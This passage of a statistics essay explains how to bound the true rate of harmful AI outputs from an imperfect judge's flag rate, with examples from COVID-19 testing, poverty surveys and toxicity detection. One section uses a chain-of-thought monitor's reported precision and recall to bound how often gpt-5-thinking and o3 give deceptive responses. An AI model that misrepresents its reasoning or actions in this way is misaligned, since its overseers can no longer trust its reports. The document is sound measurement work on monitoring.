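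*Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (Mondal and Wang, 2024) allows different limits for the false positive and false negative rates. It also shows how to get limits without labelled data, by comparing groups that share the same error rates.

Each group's flag rate is a weighted average of α and 1 − β. If the judge flags harmful outputs at least as often as benign ones, it lies between α and 1 − β. So α is at most the lowest group flag rate, and 1 − β is at least the highest.

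Suppose a judge flags 2% of ordinary traffic, 0.5% of traffic on a version for schools and 85% of responses from a red-team exercise. If its error rates are the same in all three settings, its false positive rate α is at most 0.5% and its false negative rate β is at most 15%. Without any labelled outputs, these limits put the harm rate in ordinary traffic between 1.5% and 2.4%.

The weak point is the assumption that the judge's error rates are the same for red-team and ordinary responses. Mondal and Wang suggest using groups such as people randomly assigned to be eligible for a job-training programme, since random assignment is unlikely to affect how honestly people report taking part. Red-team responses, however, differ from ordinary ones in many ways. If the judge detects blatant red-team harms but misses 40% of the subtler harms in ordinary traffic, the upper end of 2.4% could be too low.

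### Combining upper limits

People often have evidence about both the total error rate and the separate false positive and false negative rates. The obvious way to combine the limits is to compute an interval for each and keep the overlap.

For Denmark, the total-error limit of 7.3% gave 2.8% to 17.4%, and the common limit on each rate gives 0 to 11.4%. The overlap is 2.8% to 11.4%, with one end from each. (With the separate limits of 6.2% and 11.3%, the total-error limit adds nothing.)

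An overlap is a valid interval if all the limits hold, but it isn't always sharp. Each limit could allow a given harm rate for some judge, even if no single judge meets all the limits at that rate. This can't happen when all the limits are upper limits.

To see why, fix a harm rate θ and recall that a − b = p − θ, where a is the share of outputs that are false flags and b is the share that are misses. If θ is at or below p, a must be at least p − θ and b at least 0, and a judge with a = p − θ and b = 0 reaches both minimums. If θ is above p, the minimums are a = 0 and b = θ − p, and a judge can again reach both.

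With θ fixed, the false positive rate a/(1 − θ), the false negative rate b/θ and the total error rate a + b all grow with a and b, so this judge minimizes all three. If any judge meets a given upper limit at harm rate θ, this one does too. A harm rate that lies in every interval is therefore possible under all the limits together, and the overlap of the intervals is sharp.

Nicoletti and colleagues take the overlap of their limits for ten countries, which gives intervals 5.5 to 10.1 percentage points wide. Missing answers account for at least about two thirds of the width. Nicoletti and colleagues also assume that one of the two error rates is at least as large as the other. This assumption isn't an upper limit, so the proof above doesn't show that their overlaps are sharp.

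### When the judge has a minimum error rate

Suppose a team knows that its judge flags every violent short story and that harmless violent short stories make up 2% of benign outputs. The false positive rate is then at least 2%. Suppose also that the team can justify a total-error limit of 3% and that the judge flags 5% of outputs.

The total-error limit alone gives a harm rate of 2% to 8%. The minimum false positive rate alone doesn't exclude any harm rate, because any share of the outputs the judge passes could be false negatives. The two ranges therefore overlap from 2% to 8%, but a harm rate of 8% would require every error to be a false negative, and we know that some are false positives.

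The two assumptions have to be applied together. This is a small linear programming problem, in which we find the highest and lowest values of a sum whose unknowns must satisfy several linear inequalities. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer set up their bounds this way. The unknowns are the shares of outputs in the four cells of the table of truth against verdict. The two flagged cells must add up to p and the two passed cells to 1 − p, so with one judge only a and b are left to choose.

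The harm rate is θ = 0.05 − a + b, and the total-error limit is a + b ≤ 0.03. The minimum false positive rate is a ratio, a/(1 − θ) ≥ 0.02, but multiplying both sides by 1 − θ makes it linear:

a ≥ 0.02(0.95 + a − b), or 0.98a + 0.02b ≥ 0.019.

Since b can't be negative, the pairs of a and b that meet all the conditions form a triangle. The highest and lowest values of θ must occur at its corners:

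| False flags (a) | Misses (b) | Total error | Harm rate (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00% | 0 | 3.00% | 2.00% |
| 1.94% | 0 | 1.94% | 3.06% |
| 1.92% | 1.08% | 3.00% | 4.17% |

So the sharp bounds are 2% to 4.17%, while the overlap of 2% to 8% was almost three times as wide. The new upper end is below the flag rate. False flags take up at least 1.92 points of the 3-point error limit, which leaves at most 1.08 points for misses. False flags therefore outnumber misses, so the flag rate must overstate the harm rate.

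The earlier proof fails here because the judge with the fewest errors at a given harm rate may have no false positives, and the minimum rules out such a judge. One can find the corners by hand when there are two unknowns, and standard software finds them for larger problems.

### A range for each error rate

If we have a lower and an upper limit for each rate but no limit on total error, there is a simple formula. Let α lie between α₀ and ᾱ, and β between β₀ and β̄. For any given harm rate, the flag rate is lowest when the judge has the fewest false positives and the most misses, and highest in the opposite case. It can take every value in between. So θ is possible exactly when

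(1 − β̄)θ + α₀(1 − θ) ≤ p ≤ (1 − β₀)θ + ᾱ(1 − θ).

Solving both sides for θ gives

(p − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ − β₀) ≤ θ ≤ (p − α₀)/(1 − α₀ − β̄),

again cut off at 0 and 1. The solution requires both denominators to be positive, which they are whenever ᾱ + β̄ is below 1, meaning that every judge within the limits is better than chance. The flag rate must also lie between α₀ and 1 − β₀. If it doesn't, no harm rate fits and at least one of the limits is wrong. Upper limits alone, like a limit on total error, can never fail this check.

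In the running example, suppose α is between 0.5% and 1% and β is between 10% and 20%. The bounds become 1.12% to 1.89%, compared with 1.01% to 2.5% from the upper limits alone. Most of the narrowing comes from the minimum false positive rate, which implies that at least some flagged outputs are harmless.

Stoye's bounds on the COVID-19 infection rate include a special case of this formula. If a test gives no false positives and there is no selection into testing, the infection rate is the positive rate divided by the test's sensitivity, so a range for the sensitivity gives a range for the infection rate.

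Estimating error rates from labelled examples also produces ranges with both lower and upper limits. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) restricts a judge's error rates to intervals computed from human labels and looks for the single most likely answer within them. The formula above would instead give every harm rate the intervals allow.

### Error rates that move together

The formula for ranges lets α and β vary independently, so it allows the highest false positive rate to occur with the lowest false negative rate. Sometimes the evidence behind the ranges rules out that combination. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, found such a case in medicine, where researchers evaluate a new test by comparing it with an older test that also makes mistakes.

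His main example is BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. In the study submitted for its US emergency authorisation, 460 people with symptoms took both this test and a PCR test. The antigen test was positive for 99 of the 117 people who tested positive by PCR, and for 5 people who tested negative by PCR.

If PCR were always right, the antigen test's false negative rate would be 18 in 117, or 15.4%. Obradović instead assumes, based on other studies, that PCR misses 10% of infections and gives no false positives. Under these assumptions, 130 of the 460 people were infected, and PCR missed 13 of them.

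Nobody knows whether the 5 people with conflicting results were among those 13. If none of them were, the antigen test caught 99 of 130 infections and gave 5 false positives among 330 uninfected people, so β is 23.8% and α is 1.5%. If all 5 were infected, it caught 104 of 130 and gave no false positives, so β is 20% and α is 0. The more of the 5 who were infected, the lower both error rates are. On a graph of α against β, the possible pairs therefore lie on a line segment, whereas two independent ranges would allow a rectangle.

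Suppose someone uses the test to screen another population, and 5% of people test positive. If the pair of error rates is on the line segment, the infection rate is between 4.7% and 6.3%. Treating the two ranges as independent widens this to between 4.4% and 6.6%, because it allows pairs that the study rules out, such as α = 1.5% with β = 20%, which gives the lower end.

The difference is greatest in relative terms if 22.6% of people test positive, the same share as in the original study. Every pair on the line segment then gives an infection rate of 28.3%, so the only remaining uncertainty is sampling error. Independent ranges would still give 26.9% to 29.7%. Obradović proves that ignoring the link between the two rates widens the bounds on prevalence unless the study determines both rates exactly.

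A team that checks its judge against fallible human labels faces the same problem. If the labellers overlook some harmful outputs, a flag that looks like a false positive may be correct. Whether it is correct affects both of the judge's error rates, and treating the labels as correct can make a limit too low. In Obradović's example, a β̄ of 15.4% would have been below every false negative rate that his assumptions allow.

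If the reference test's error rates are uncertain, Obradović repeats the calculation for each plausible pair of error rates and keeps every infection rate that at least one pair allows. This widens the bounds, but they remain narrower than those from independent ranges.

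## Judges that err in one direction only, and other known error patterns

The harm rate can exceed the flag rate only if the judge misses some harmful outputs, and it can be lower only if the judge flags some harmless ones. If the judge is known to make only one of these errors, the flag rate is therefore one end of the interval of possible harm rates.

Suppose the judge never flags a benign output. Then a = 0 in θ = p − a + b, which leaves

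θ = p + b.

If the judge never flags a harmless output, the flag rate p is a lower bound on the share of outputs that are harmful. The upper bound is still p + λ when the total error rate is at most λ, and p/(1 − β̄) when the false negative rate is at most β̄.

Now suppose the judge never misses a harmful output. Then b = 0 and

θ = p − a,

so the flag rate is a ceiling. The lower end is p − λ under a total-error limit and (p − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ) under a limit on the false positive rate, or 0 if these are negative.

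For the running example, with p = 2%, the intervals are:

| What we know about the errors | No numerical limit | λ = 1% | ᾱ = 1%, β̄ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds may occur | 0 to 100% | 1% to 3% | 1.01% to 2.5% |
| No false positives | 2% to 100% | 2% to 3% | 2% to 2.5% |
| No misses | 0 to 2% | 1% to 2% | 1.01% to 2% |

All of these bounds are sharp. Each judge we used earlier to prove the two-sided intervals sharp made only one kind of error, so these judges still attain every remaining value.

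If the judge never misses a harmful output, θ is at most 2%, even with no numerical limit on the false positive rate. This helps a developer who wants to show that harm is rare. Ruling out false positives doesn't help with that, because it raises the lower bound on θ and leaves the upper bound unchanged.

### When a positive is proof

Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error*, include one-directional error among the assumptions that an analyst can add to a linear program. They connect this assumption with data that contain only positive labels, which are common in ecology and public health. For example, a confirmed sighting proves that a species lives in a forest, but the lack of one does little to show that the species is absent.

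Survey researchers often assume that nobody falsely reports receiving a government benefit, but that many recipients fail to report it. Kreider, Pepper and colleagues, in *Identifying the Effects of SNAP (Food Stamps) on Child Health Outcomes*, describe "extensive systematic underreporting of participation status" in the US food stamp programme. Under that assumption, if 10% of households report getting food stamps and at most 30% of recipient households don't report them, the true share is between 10% and 14.3%.

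The assumption is only roughly true. In *Errors in Reporting and Imputation of Government Benefits and Their Implications*, Celhay, Meyer and Mittag studied three large US household surveys and found that failure to report was the main problem, but false positives also occurred. A large share of the false positives came from imputed answers, which fill the gaps when people don't respond, so the assumption is safer for answers that people gave themselves. An AI judge can also produce false positives this way if its software records a flag whenever the judge's reply is unreadable.

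Stoye assumes that PCR tests for COVID-19 have no false positives, so the number of positive tests sets a floor on infections in the whole population, regardless of who gets tested. If 1% of people take a test and 20% of them test positive, at least 0.2% of the population is infected. Stoye also assumes that the test detects at most 95% of infections, which raises the floor to 0.21%.

He says that allowing for false positives would be straightforward. His main conclusion, that the infection was much deadlier than influenza in Italy, doesn't depend on ruling them out. It requires an upper limit on how many people had caught the infection, and false positives could only lower that number.

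### AI judges that seem to make no false positives

Some AI judges come close to erring in one direction only. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, tested a large model, Nemotron-3-Super, on 898 conversations between software developers that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The model flagged none of the 696 non-toxic conversations and only 101 of the 202 toxic ones.

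A perfect score of 696 out of 696 isn't enough to treat every flag as proof. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.4% would pass that test about 6% of the time. The researchers then labelled 0.76% of a much larger set of conversations as toxic. If the judge caught half of those and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the rest, more than half of its flags would be wrong.

For the larger set, Rahman and colleagues used a smaller model, Ministral, which flagged 805 of 124,757 conversations. A second program picked out 1,874 conversations where Ministral's verdict looked unreliable, and people reread those. The researchers then checked a random sample of the others. Of 200 flags in that sample, 7 were wrong. One of those seven conversations involved name-calling, so the number of false positives depends on what counts as toxic.

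The direction of the errors also depends on the judge. ToxiShield, a detector built for software discussions, misclassified about 16% of the conversations in the same random sample. It tended to flag isolated frustration or negative wording regardless of context. Its flag rate would therefore be a poor lower bound, although Ministral's is a fairly good one on the same website.

Chen and colleagues consider a weaker assumption for a judge that reads each output several times, namely that no benign output is flagged every time and no harmful output is passed every time. They call even this "rarely credible for LLMs" and prefer small limits on both errors, backed by labelled examples.

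### When a pass is proof

The opposite assumption, that a judge never misses harm, can hold if every harmful output must have a feature that a program can detect. Suppose "harmful" means that an output contains a password from a stored list, character for character. A program that flags every output containing a string from the list can't miss a harmful output, though it may also flag many outputs in which the string is just an ordinary word. If the definition also covers passwords that the model spells backwards, the program can miss harm.

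Nicoletti and colleagues use this logic for households that reported only part of their income. Leaving out a source of income can make a household look poorer but not richer. If the reported part is above the poverty line, the household isn't poor, assuming its members reported that part correctly. If it is below the line, the household might or might not be poor.

In Denmark, 14.4% of people in the survey lived in households with incomplete income data. Without the partial income figures, anywhere from none to all of these people could be poor, which alone would make the interval for the poverty rate 14.4 percentage points wide. About 5% of people in the survey had a partial income below the poverty line, so using these figures reduces that width to about 5 points.

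Flagging nearly everything isn't enough to rule out misses. Llama-3.1-8B did so in the benchmark results quoted earlier and still missed some harmful items.

### Checking every flag

A team can have people reread every flagged output and drop the wrong flags, so it doesn't have to assume that its judge makes no false positives. When harm is rare, there are few flags to reread, but searching for misses would mean rereading the many outputs the judge passed.

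Suppose people reread all 2,000 flags in the running example and confirm 1,500, or 1.5% of all outputs. If they are always right, the confirmed flags are the output of a new judge with no false positives. The new judge misses exactly the harmful outputs that the old one missed, so the limit β̄ = 20% still applies:

1.5% ≤ θ ≤ 1.5%/0.8 = 1.875%.

Before the check, the interval was 1.01% to 2.5%, about four times as wide. Unlike simply assuming there are no false positives, checking also lowers the upper end, because the 500 false flags no longer count towards p.

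Checking also helps with a total-error limit. The 500 false flags use up half of λ = 1%, which leaves at most 500 misses, so θ is between 1.5% and 2%. Without a numerical limit, θ could still be anything from 1.5% to 99.5%.

The two ends depend on different things that the checkers must get right:

- **For the lower end, they must not confirm benign outputs.** If 100 of the 1,500 confirmed outputs are benign, the floor falls to 1.4%.
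- **For the upper end, they must not clear harmful outputs.** If they clear a tenth of the harmful outputs that the judge flagged, the judge and checkers together may miss 28% of all harmful outputs, and the upper end rises to 2.08%.

The checkers must also use the definition of harm that the team used when it set β̄. If they confirm only severe cases but β̄ is an upper limit on how often the judge misses harm of any severity, dividing by 1 − β̄ doesn't give a valid bound for either definition.

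The GitHub study gives some idea of how reliable checkers are. Two researchers reread the 1,874 selected conversations in a combined 16 hours or so, roughly half a minute per conversation. They could see Ministral's verdict and explanation as they read, which may have pulled them towards agreeing with it. On 200 conversations that both read, their agreement measured by kappa was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On 500 conversations from the later random sample it was 0.978, so they disagreed more on the difficult cases.

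*Partially Identified Prevalence Estimation under Misclassification using the Kappa Coefficient* (Kunz, Augustin and Küchenhoff, 2010) bounds prevalence when two readers have the same error rates and err independently. If their kappa is below 1, the true odds that an item is positive lie between the odds the readers report multiplied by kappa and those odds divided by kappa.

If our checkers each confirm three flags for every one they clear, the reported odds are 3 to 1. With a kappa of 0.78, the true odds are between 2.34 and 3.85 to 1, so between 1,401 and 1,587 of the 2,000 flags are correct. The interval for θ widens from 1.5%–1.875% to 1.40%–1.98%. It could be wider still, because checkers who find the same outputs confusing don't err independently.

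Molinari describes related work in economics on partly verified data. That work extends Horowitz and Manski's bounds and applies them to school performance when some pupils' test scores might not be valid.

### A floor near zero

Without checking, the no-false-positive assumption is riskiest when flags are rare. The table shows how the floor falls if the false positive rate may be slightly above zero:

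| Limit on false positives (ᾱ) | Floor when p = 2% | Floor when p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.09% |
| 0.05% | 1.95% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 1.90% | 0 |

When a judge flags 0.1% of outputs, wrongly flagging one benign output in 2,000 halves the lower bound on the share of outputs that are harmful. The same false positive rate barely changes the bound when the judge flags 2% of outputs.

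OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* similarly warns that conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in how the company measures them can significantly change the reported numbers.

Finkelstein and colleagues suggest relaxing such an assumption by allowing small violations and varying their size. Here, the size would be the share of all outputs that are falsely flagged, and the lower bound would fall by exactly that share. But a flag rate of 0.1% gives only 100 flags in 100,000 outputs, so rereading them all is usually better.

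### Equal error rates

Sometimes we know how the two error rates compare but not what they are. Nicoletti and colleagues credit Molinari with two such assumptions: that the rates are equal, and that one is at least as high as the other.

Suppose a software fault reverses a random share e of otherwise perfect verdicts. It hits harmful and benign outputs equally often, so α = β = e. The equation for the flag rate becomes

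p = (1 − e)θ + e(1 − θ) = θ + e(1 − 2θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − e)/(1 − 2e).

Let e be anything from 0 to λ, with λ below one half. If p is also below one half, θ falls steadily as e rises. It equals p when e = 0 and reaches its lowest value when e = λ, so

max(0, (p − λ)/(1 − 2λ)) ≤ θ ≤ p.

These bounds are sharp, because θ takes every value between them as e changes. In the running example with λ = 1%, the bounds are 1.02% and 2%. If p is above one half, the upper and lower bounds swap, so θ is at least p. If p is exactly one half, so is θ, because the two kinds of error cancel out.

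The flag rate is an upper bound on the harm rate here because benign outputs outnumber harmful ones. At a harm rate of 2%, there are 49 benign outputs for every harmful one. If the judge has the same error rate on both, it makes 49 false flags for every miss, so the flag rate is higher than the harm rate.

Assuming that the two error rates are equal barely narrows the interval when both already have the same low limit. Limiting each rate separately to 1% gives 1.01% to 2.02%, almost the same interval as assuming equality. The assumption matters more when the limits are higher and harm is more common. For p = 30% and λ = 20%, separate limits give 12.5% to 37.5%, while equality gives 16.7% to 30%.

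When flags are rare, however, assuming equal error rates is a very strong assumption about how many harmful outputs the judge misses. If both error rates equal e, the flag rate must lie between e and 1 − e. A judge that flags 2% of outputs therefore can't have an e between 2% and 98%, so if e is below one half, the judge must catch at least 98% of harmful outputs. In practice, the two rates can be far from equal. Nemotron, for example, made no false positives but missed half of the toxic conversations.

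If e may exceed one half, the possible harm rates can form two separate ranges. Suppose p = 30% and e is at most 80%. Then e must be either at most 30%, which gives a harm rate between 0 and 30%, or between 70% and 80%, which gives a harm rate between 83.3% and 100%. In the upper range, the judge is wrong so often that most of the outputs it passes are harmful, as might happen if someone had swapped the labels.

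Kunz and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, arguing that a test which fails this condition contains no useful information. That is true when the sum is exactly 1, but a judge that is nearly always wrong is very informative once someone notices and reverses its verdicts. A better reason to discard the upper range is that a few labelled examples would normally reveal the problem.

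### When one error rate is higher

Suppose the false negative rate is no higher than the false positive rate, β ≤ α. The excess of false flags over misses is then

a − b = α(1 − θ) − βθ ≥ α(1 − 2θ).

The right-hand side isn't negative if at most half of all outputs are harmful. False flags then make up at least as large a share of outputs as misses do, so θ can't exceed p.

We also have to rule out harm rates above one half. Since α ≥ β, the flag rate is at least (1 − β)θ + β(1 − θ). This lower bound is above one half if β is below one half and most outputs are harmful. So if the judge misses less than half of the harmful outputs, a flag rate below one half rules out a harm rate above one half.

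The lower end is the same as before, because a judge with no misses satisfies β ≤ α. Knowing that β ≤ α therefore gives the same interval as knowing that the judge never misses. In the running example, with ᾱ = 1% and β̄ = 20%, that interval is 1.01% to 2%.

The reverse order, β ≥ α, is much less useful when harm is rare. It leaves the upper end unchanged, because a judge with no false positives satisfies it. For the lower end, note that α can't exceed either limit, since α ≤ β ≤ β̄. Call the smaller limit m. Because β is at least α, the excess of false flags over misses is at most m(1 − 2θ), so

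p − θ ≤ m(1 − 2θ).

If m is below one half, this gives

θ ≥ (p − m)/(1 − 2m).

With m = 1%, the lower end rises only from 1.01% to 1.02%. Here are the results for all three patterns, with p = 2%:

| Pattern | λ = 1% | ᾱ = 1%, β̄ = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates (α = β) | 1.02% to 2% | 1.02% to 2% |
| False negative rate no higher (β ≤ α) | 1% to 2% | 1.01% to 2% |
| False negative rate no lower (β ≥ α) | 1.02% to 3% | 1.02% to 2.5% |

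Four of the five judges in the earlier table of published error rates had a higher false negative rate than false positive rate, which is the less useful order for developers.

Nicoletti and colleagues assume the same order for poverty, arguing that poor people misreport their status more often than others because some hide their poverty out of stigma. The Norwegian error rates quoted earlier support this. Their results hardly changed when they raised or lowered the poverty line by half.

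The intervals they publish, however, appear to use the bounds for the opposite order. In the Netherlands, 10.9% of people with complete incomes were poor by their own answers. The published upper end for the whole country is 14.2%, which one gets by capping the true rate among those people at 10.9% and counting everyone with a partial income below the line as poor. But that cap is valid only if β ≤ α. Under the order they state and their limit of 11.3%, the true rate among people with complete incomes could be 12.3%, and the upper end for the country would be about 15.5%.

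### How much higher the false negative rate must be

For the flag rate to be a floor, β has to be larger than α by a wide enough margin. For a judge that is better than chance, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives θ ≥ p exactly when

pβ ≥ (1 − p)α.

For a flag rate p of 2% to be a floor on the true rate of harmful outputs, the judge's false negative rate must be at least 49 times its false positive rate. At a flag rate of 0.1%, the ratio must be at least 999. A team that can defend such a ratio can use p as a floor without claiming that the judge never produces false positives.

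A smaller ratio still helps a little. In the running example, with ᾱ = 1% and β̄ = 20%, the lower end rises from 1.01% to 1.27% if β is at least 20 times α.

Chen and colleagues include an optional assumption, called directional asymmetry, that limits this ratio. Like the margin over chance, this limit needs independent evidence.

The GitHub study provides such evidence for Ministral. The reviewers overturned 14 of its flags and found 155 misses among the conversations they reread. In the random sample of the rest, 7 of 200 flags were wrong and 4 of 4,800 passes were toxic. Scaling up the sample counts gives roughly 40 false flags and 260 misses in total, or a false positive rate of about 0.03% and a false negative rate of about 25%.

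Ministral flagged 0.65% of conversations, so β had to be at least 154 times α for that figure to be a lower bound on the true share of toxic conversations. The estimated ratio is over 700, and it stays above 300 even at the unfavourable ends of the study's 95% confidence intervals. If the reviewers were right, the flag rate was therefore a lower bound despite Ministral's false positives, and the true share was about 0.82%.

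## Limits on the share of flags and of passes that are wrong

People who check a judge usually start from its verdicts. In the GitHub study, for example, reviewers reread samples of the judge's flags and passes and counted the mistakes in each. This measures φ, the share of flags that are wrong, and ω, the share of passes that are wrong. It doesn't directly measure α or β, because their denominators are the numbers of benign and harmful outputs, which nobody knows yet.

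The harmful outputs are the correct flags plus the harmful passes, so

θ = (1 − φ)p + ω(1 − p).

Suppose we can defend the limits φ ≤ φ̄ and ω ≤ ω̄. The harm rate is lowest if φ is at its limit and ω is zero, and highest if φ is zero and ω is at its limit:

(1 − φ̄)p ≤ θ ≤ p + ω̄(1 − p).

If φ̄ = 20% and ω̄ = 0.1% in the running example, at least 1,600 of the 2,000 flags are correct and at most 98 of the 98,000 passes are harmful. The harm rate is therefore between 1.6% and 2.1%.

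These bounds are sharp. Whatever the flag rate, the share of flags that are wrong, φ, and the share of passes that are harmful, ω, can take any values within their limits, so θ can take every value between the bounds. Chen and colleagues prove that each bound is also sharp when only the limit it depends on is known.

### Floor and ceiling when harm is rare

The lower bound is a fixed fraction of the flag rate and is above zero unless φ̄ is 100%, because assuming that φ is below 100% already assumes that some flags are correct. A team can justify that assumption by rereading flags. At p = 0.1%, φ̄ = 20% gives a lower bound of 0.08%. Getting the same bound from a limit on the false positive rate would require ᾱ = 0.02%, or one wrongly flagged output per 5,000 benign ones.

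The upper end is harder to bring down, because ω̄ applies to nearly all outputs:

| Limit on missed-harm share (ω̄) | Upper end when p = 2% | Upper end when p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.01% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2.98% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 5.1% |

As with a limit on total error, a judge that passes everything can meet ω̄ = 1% when harm is rare. The upper end also can't fall below ω̄, even if the judge flags nothing. With a limit on the false negative rate, the upper end is instead p/(1 − β̄), which falls to zero as p does.

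Nicoletti and colleagues, who introduced limits on φ and ω in their poverty study, use a single limit λ for both, which makes the interval exactly λ wide at every flag rate p. They find that applying the same λ to α and β instead gives a narrower interval when p is below λ(1 − λ). For example, with λ = 1% and p = 0.1%, limiting α and β gives an interval of 0 to 0.101%, while limiting φ and ω gives 0.099% to 1.099%.

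Both φ and ω change with the mix of outputs, even if α and β stay the same. The earlier judge with α = 10% and β = 2% has a φ of 9% on a half-harmful test set and 91% on traffic that is 1% harmful, while its ω falls from 2.2% to 0.02%. So a φ̄ estimated on a test set with a lot of harm can be far too low for real traffic, and both limits should come from rereading a random sample of that traffic.

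### Precision and recall

Developers of AI monitors often report precision, which is 1 − φ, and recall, which is 1 − β. We can count the correct flags in two ways, as a share of the flags or as a share of the harmful outputs:

precision × p = recall × θ.

If precision is at least π and recall is at least r, then θ is lowest when precision is π and recall is 100%, and highest when precision is 100% and recall is r. So

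πp ≤ θ ≤ p/r,

with the upper end cut off at 1. The bounds are sharp, and the judges from the earlier proofs show why. For θ at or below p, use a judge that flags every harmful output and has a precision of θ/p. For θ above p, use a judge with no false flags and a recall of p/θ.

This pair of limits works well for rare harm because both ends of the range are multiples of the flag rate, so neither ᾱ (for the floor) nor ω̄ (for the ceiling) has to be tiny.

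OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains the numbers needed for such an interval. OpenAI used a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and flags deceptive responses, meaning those that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. On conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking and 4.8% of those from the earlier model o3. On an internal dataset, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%.

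| Model | Flag rate | Bounds if precision ≥ 81% and recall ≥ 84% | Deception rate if both estimates are exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 2.1% | 1.7% to 2.5% | 2.0% |
| o3 | 4.8% | 3.9% to 5.7% | 4.6% |

The upper ends depend only on recall. They hold if the monitor catches at least 84% of deceptive responses in real use, as it did in the dataset. Recall could be lower if the kinds of deception in real use differ from those in the dataset, which combined several types, some of them minor.

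The lower ends are more doubtful, because precision also depends on how common deception was in the dataset. If half of the conversations were deceptive, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% would imply a false positive rate of about 20%. At that rate, the monitor would have flagged about a fifth of real responses, but it flagged only 2.1%. The dataset's error rates could hold in real use only if at most about 10% of its conversations were deceptive.

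If the share was 5%, the false positive rate is 1.04%. If both error rates carry over, the deception rate for gpt-5-thinking is 1.3%, below the 1.7% floor, and the monitor's precision is 51% on gpt-5-thinking and 79% on o3. With the same false positive rate on both models, precision is higher for the model that deceives more often, so a precision of 81% can't be right for both. Rereading a random sample of each model's flags would give a better floor.

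### What "5% false positives" means

If a developer claims that a judge has "5% false positives", we need to know whether 5% is φ or α. The same goes for "5% false negatives", which could be ω or β. When harm is rare, the choice changes the bounds a great deal:

| Claim, read as an upper limit | p = 2% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% false positives, meaning φ | θ is at least 1.9% | θ is at least 0.095% |
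| 5% false positives, meaning α | θ is at least 0 | θ is at least 0 |
| 5% false negatives, meaning ω | θ is at most 6.9% | θ is at most 5.1% |
| 5% false negatives, meaning β | θ is at most 2.1% | θ is at most 0.105% |

Reading α as φ makes the floor too high. Reading ω as β makes the ceiling too low, which is the more dangerous mistake when deciding whether a model is safe enough.

The first mistake can cause a very large error at real harm rates. OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of outputs from GPT-5.4 Thinking comply with its harassment policy without other safeguards, which leaves about 47 violations in 100,000 outputs. A judge that catches all 47 and has a false positive rate of 5% would also flag 4,998 benign outputs, so 99% of its flags would be wrong. Someone who takes the 5% to be φ would conclude that at least 4,792 outputs are harmful, about a hundred times too many. The correct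 formula, (p − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ) with ᾱ = 5%, gives a floor of 47.

### The dispute over COVID-19 tests

Economists disagreed in 2020 about whether to limit ω or β for COVID-19 tests. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) bounded infection rates in Illinois, New York and Italy when less than 2% of each population had been tested. They assumed that all positive results and 60% to 90% of negative results were correct. In our terms, φ is zero and ω is between 10% and 40%.

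They had no firm figure for how often negative COVID-19 results were correct, so they looked to influenza, for which a 2014 study of rapid tests had found that 85.3% of negative results were correct. They warned that the COVID-19 figure might change as testing methods and the people being tested changed.

Manski and Molinari's only assumption about untested people was that they were no more likely to be infected than tested people. This was plausible because getting a test usually required symptoms or contact with an infected person. The upper bound for the whole population is then the same as for tested people, p + 0.4(1 − p). In Italy, 18.4% of tests had come back positive by April 6, so at most 51% of the population had been infected. The lower bound was 0.3%.

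Stoye objected that the assumed range for negative results determines much of the answer before anyone looks at the data. If at least 10% of negative results are wrong, at least 10% of the people tested must be infected, even if every test comes back negative. The upper bound on the infected share can never fall below 40%.

The range also implies something about the test's sensitivity, 1 − β. Stoye works this out for a population in which 10% of tests are positive. For comparison, the second row starts from his own preferred limits on sensitivity:

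| Assumption | Infected, among people tested | Sensitivity | Negative results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 90% of negative results are correct | 19% to 46% | 22% to 53% | 60% to 90% |
| Sensitivity is 70% to 95% | 10.5% to 14.3% | 70% to 95% | 95.2% to 99.4% |

Stoye considers a sensitivity of 22% to 53% far below any plausible value. The example is close to real data, since 9.2% of tests in Illinois were positive on March 16. For that day, the upper bound on the population's infection rate is 45.5% under Manski and Molinari's assumptions and 13.1% under Stoye's.

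In New York, the share of positive tests rose from 13.4% to 40.8% in three weeks. If the reliability of negative results stayed within the same range throughout, sensitivity must have risen from between 28% and 61% to between 63% and 87%. These ranges don't overlap, so the assumption implies that the test improved. Stoye accepts that it might have, but thinks a supposedly weak assumption shouldn't require it.

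He also finds a tension between the two assumptions behind the upper end. It assumes that a large share of negative results is wrong, which is more likely if testing concentrates on infected people. But it also assumes that untested people are infected at the same rate as tested people, and under such testing their rate should be much lower.

Medical researchers mostly estimate sensitivity, and doctors' guides calculate the reliability of a negative result from sensitivity and prevalence. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* similarly treats sensitivity and specificity as reasonably well known and prevalence as the main unknown.

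Manski and Molinari's method doesn't depend on the range they chose. They accept in a footnote that a researcher could instead limit sensitivity and, if there are no false positives, use that to derive limits on the reliability of negative results. Sensitivity isn't a fixed property of a test either. Stoye acknowledges evidence that it may be lower for infected people without symptoms, who may carry less virus.

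Stoye has the better case on the range of 60% to 90%, which came largely from another disease and implied sensitivities out of line with studies of COVID-19 tests. But his objection is weaker when ω comes from checking negatives in the population of interest. If a team rereads a random sample of a judge's passes and finds that 0.1% are harmful, ω does largely determine the upper end, but that is because the team has measured how much harm the judge missed.

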